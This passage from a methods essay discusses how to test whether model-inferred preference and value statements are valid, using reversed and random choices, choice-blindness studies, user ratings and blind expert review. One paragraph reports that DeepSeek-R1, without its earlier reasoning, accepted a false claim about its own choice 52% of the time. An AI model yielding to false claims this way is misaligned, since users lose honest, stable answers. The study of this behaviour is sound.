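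A statement can also predict choices for the wrong reason. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined people's preferences between model-written descriptions of emotions. A simple classifier given only the name of the model that wrote each description predicted the preferences with a weighted F-score of 65.5 out of 100. When the researchers shuffled the model names so that they no longer matched the preferences, the score fell to 47.3. The classifier did not use the text of the descriptions, so its score does not show which qualities people liked.

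The same shortcut could affect the PRISM constitutions that Findeis and colleagues derived for a regional group. Mistral-7b wrote the winning reply in every pair, so any consistent feature of its style would have predicted the choices. The group's apparent preference for conciseness may only reflect how Mistral-7b writes.

### Reversing and randomising the choices

A model that uses the choices should write different statements when the choices change. A researcher can check this with two controls. The first reverses every choice but keeps the replies the same, so that evidence for "prefers shorter replies" becomes evidence for "prefers longer replies". The second, suggested earlier for saturation curves, decides each choice by coin toss.

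Suppose a researcher runs discovery 20 times with each version of a person's data. The table shows how many runs produced each statement (the numbers are invented):

| Statement | Original choices | Reversed choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefers shorter replies" | 17 | 0 | 3 |
| "Prefers clear, helpful replies" | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| "Prefers polite replies" | 15 | 2 | 14 |

"Prefers shorter replies" passes both controls. "Prefers clear, helpful replies" appears whatever the person chose, so the researcher should discard it. The statement about politeness nearly disappears when the researcher reverses the choices, so it would pass if that were the only control. But it appears almost as often with random choices as with the real ones. The model apparently writes that people like politeness unless the evidence contradicts it, and this person's choices added almost nothing. Both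 controls would also detect the model that writes "prefers working code" about every programmer.

The researcher should toss the coins again for each run, because a single random set may contain a pattern. If nine comparisons have a clearly shorter reply, coin tosses would pick the shorter one at least seven times in 9% of random sets. A model that reported this pattern would have read the evidence correctly, but the pattern would be due to chance. The real person's choice of the shorter reply in seven out of nine comparisons could also be due to chance.

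Models can learn a consistent pattern even from random choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human choices after swapping the winner and loser in a growing share of the pairs. Swapping half of the pairs at random leaves no information about what people preferred, but the scores from models trained on those pairs still correlated with reply length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for models trained on the original choices. Researchers therefore have to measure what statements random choices produce, rather than assume the statements will be random.

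Wu's experiment also shows that prediction accuracy is a poor way to detect faulty evidence. Swapping 10% of the pairs reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice.

Passing both controls shows that a statement depends on the person's choices, but not that it gives the reason for them. If someone's chosen replies are shorter and free of bullet points, then "prefers shorter replies" and "dislikes bulleted lists" will both pass. Telling them apart requires new choices between replies that differ in only one of these properties.

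### Comparing statements with people's reasons

Movva and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment in which annotators had written down why they preferred a reply. WIMHF had not used these explanations. A language model judged whether any of the four features active for a pair matched the annotator's explanation, and it found a match in 60.4% of cases. With four random features that were inactive for the pair, the rate was 33.3%.

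The high rate for random features shows how easily a short or vague explanation can match something. Correcting for this rate, as for chance agreement, gives (60.4 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3), or about 41%.

Even this may overstate the evidence. People naturally explain a choice by mentioning a difference between the two replies. Active features describe such differences, while inactive features describe something the replies share or both lack, so they are an easy baseline to beat. The result is good evidence that WIMHF finds differences that people notice, but weaker evidence that it identifies which difference decided the choice. A harder test would check whether the explanation matched the feature with the greatest effect on the predicted choice more often than it matched the other three active features.

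Movva and colleagues also asked three outside machine-learning researchers to assess 47 features that significantly predicted preferences. The researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. Like the match with explanations, these ratings support the descriptions more than they support any claim about causes.

People may also be wrong about their own reasons. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by supposed differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

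Wu tested whether the same thing happens with chatbot replies. Fifty people chose between pairs of replies and then explained their choices on a separate page. In 200 cases, that page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer came to be called the morning star through an association with Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

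These conditions made mistakes easy, because people could no longer see both replies and probably didn't care much about the subject. Some explanations also fitted the reply the person had really chosen, so the original reason had not always been lost. The experiment shows that a person can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, though it doesn't show that explanations are worthless. Researchers should ask for reasons while both replies are still on the screen. If a statement matches an explanation but doesn't predict later choices, they should trust the choices more than the explanation.

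Replacing the people with models would not avoid the problem. Wu had 15 models choose between replies and then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%.

### Asking the person

The most direct check is to show people the statements and ask whether they are true. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, did this with 64 employees of the music service Deezer. Three models each wrote four profiles of every participant from listening histories covering between 30 days and a year. Participants rated these 12 profiles, mixed with five profiles of other people, from 1 to 7.

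People readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. Everyone might give a high rating to a profile such as "enjoys a varied mix of music". The best part of the design is that participants also rated strangers' profiles. If the profiles were all that vague, participants would have rated the strangers' as highly as their own. They rated their own higher, so the models had captured something about them.

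The ratings depended significantly on which model had written the profile, but not on the length of the listening history. One participant gave Gemini's profile a 7 and DeepSeek's and Llama's a 4, although all three models had received the same data. Llama's profiles got the highest ratings overall and tended to name specific artists and tracks, against instructions. Some participants liked that, while others complained about track names that didn't exist. A rating therefore reflects both whether a profile is true and whether the participant likes how it is written.

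Ratings were also only weakly related to how well the profiles worked for recommending music, and for DeepSeek there was no clear relationship. Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for the user to read and another for the recommender. That might improve both, but the user would then be checking a description that the recommender doesn't use.

People can also correct inferences as a model makes them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had about 900 people make 20 choices each, either between films or between actions in a moral dilemma. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences, such as how much they like highly emotional films. One group could affirm or remove each inference. Another could move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then compared a preference model that used this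 feedback with one that used only the choices:

| Choices | Feedback | Change in accuracy on held-out choices | Preference for the summary that used feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | Affirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Moral dilemmas | Select a level | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films | Affirm or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films | Select a level | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

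Feedback usually helped, especially early on, when the system had seen few choices. The third row is a warning. Affirming and removing inferences about films did not improve the predictions, but participants clearly preferred the resulting summaries. They may have recognised their own answers in them. (The comparison isn't exact, because the summaries came from settings fixed before the study, while Wojtowicz and colleagues tuned the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards.)

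A developer who lets users approve inferences should include a few drawn from other people's choices. If users affirm "likes suspense" about as often when it is based on a stranger's choices as when it is based on their own, their approval is not evidence that the inference is true. This could happen often, given that Wu's participants defended replies they had rejected.

### Expert review

Researchers often check a model's output by having people review it. Huang and colleagues had six reviewers examine the values that Claude had extracted from 80 conversations. The reviewers were asked to think of the values they would have listed, then judge whether the output covered them and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little. They accepted 93.8% of the outputs for the users' values. The better-known figure, 98.8%, is the acceptance rate for Claude's values, not people's.

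Both figures measure plausibility. Reviewers who accept "family bonds" for a conversation might also have accepted "togetherness" or "tradition", so a second run could produce a different list and still get 98.8%. The team also didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another, and the reviewers knew they were looking at a model's work.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem with a blind comparison. Three trained people and five models applied a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then judged 855 pairs of code sets, each pair for the same message, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each set. The researcher could answer that one set was better, that both were adequate, or that neither was.

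If Liu and colleagues had measured only agreement, the models would have looked poor. The average overlap (intersection over union) between a person's codes and a model's was 0.30, compared with 0.52 between two people. But in the 515 pairs where the expert preferred either a person's codes or a model's, the people won 265 times and the models 250, which is close to an even split. The result for each model was:

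| Model | Overlap with human coders | Comparisons won against human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |

Agreement was somewhat informative here. The three models that overlapped most with people also won more often than the other two. Human coders had also assigned 12% of the codes that only one of the five models assigned, and 63% of the codes that all five assigned. The better models were about as good as the people, but the overlap did not show this.

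Stability between runs was less informative. The researchers ran four of the five models twice, and kappa between the two runs was at least 0.87 for each. Because only one model was not run twice, these four include at least one of the two models that lost significantly more often than they won.

The differences between individual codes are more striking. The human coders agreed fairly well about when a message concerned skills in English language arts (an overlap of 0.48). In pairs where only one side had used that code, the expert chose the side that had used it 61% of the time when that side was a model and 30% when it was a person. The human coders seem to have shared a habit of using this code too rarely. For tiered scaffolding, which means planning support for students at different levels, the expert chose the side that had used the code 86% of the time when it was a person and 27%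 when it was a model.

These percentages are rough, because half of the codes had 18 or fewer such pairs. The expert also chose between whole sets, so a code could benefit from the others in its set. More importantly, Liu and colleagues had only one expert, so nobody knows how reliable this check on validity is or whether another expert would have made the same choices.

Experts can judge whether a code fits a message by reading the message, but "prefers shorter replies" is a claim about a person, so they can't judge it the same way. *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, tested three small models on 20 conversations in which people discussed their values. The models agreed well with human coders about which values came up (kappa of at least 0.81), but less consistently about how important each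 value was to the speaker. The study didn't compare either set of judgments with the speakers' own rankings, so we can't tell whether the models or the coders were right when they disagreed about importance.

### When people see different values in the same text

Sometimes there may be no single correct answer to compare with. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, had 1,079 people rate 5,211 social media posts for 19 basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble when judging other people, while others saw little or no humility in it.

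When two raters ordered the 19 values for the same post, the average rank correlation between their orderings was only 0.201, even though all of the raters had completed training and passed a test. The average between a person and GPT-4o was lower, at 0.165.

The measure exaggerates the disagreement. Most values are absent from most posts, so if two people each find one value, but not the same one, their correlation is about −0.05, although they agree that the other 17 are absent. If neither finds any values, the correlation is undefined and the pair doesn't count. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring how much people agree.

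As reflexive researchers would expect, the disagreement depended partly on who was reading. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts each person's ratings by combining a version of GPT-4o trained on the raters' shared judgements with that person's answers to 25 calibration questions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.334 with the person's own ratings, compared with 0.260 for the average rating of everyone else who had seen the post.

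Preference statements about qualities such as humility have the same difficulty. Suppose a model infers that someone "prefers humble replies", but the statement predicts their choices badly. The person may not care about humility, or may disagree with the model about which replies are humble. To find out, the developer can ask the person which reply in each pair they prefer and which seems humbler to them. If they usually prefer the one they find humbler, the statement is true, and the model has been applying it wrongly.
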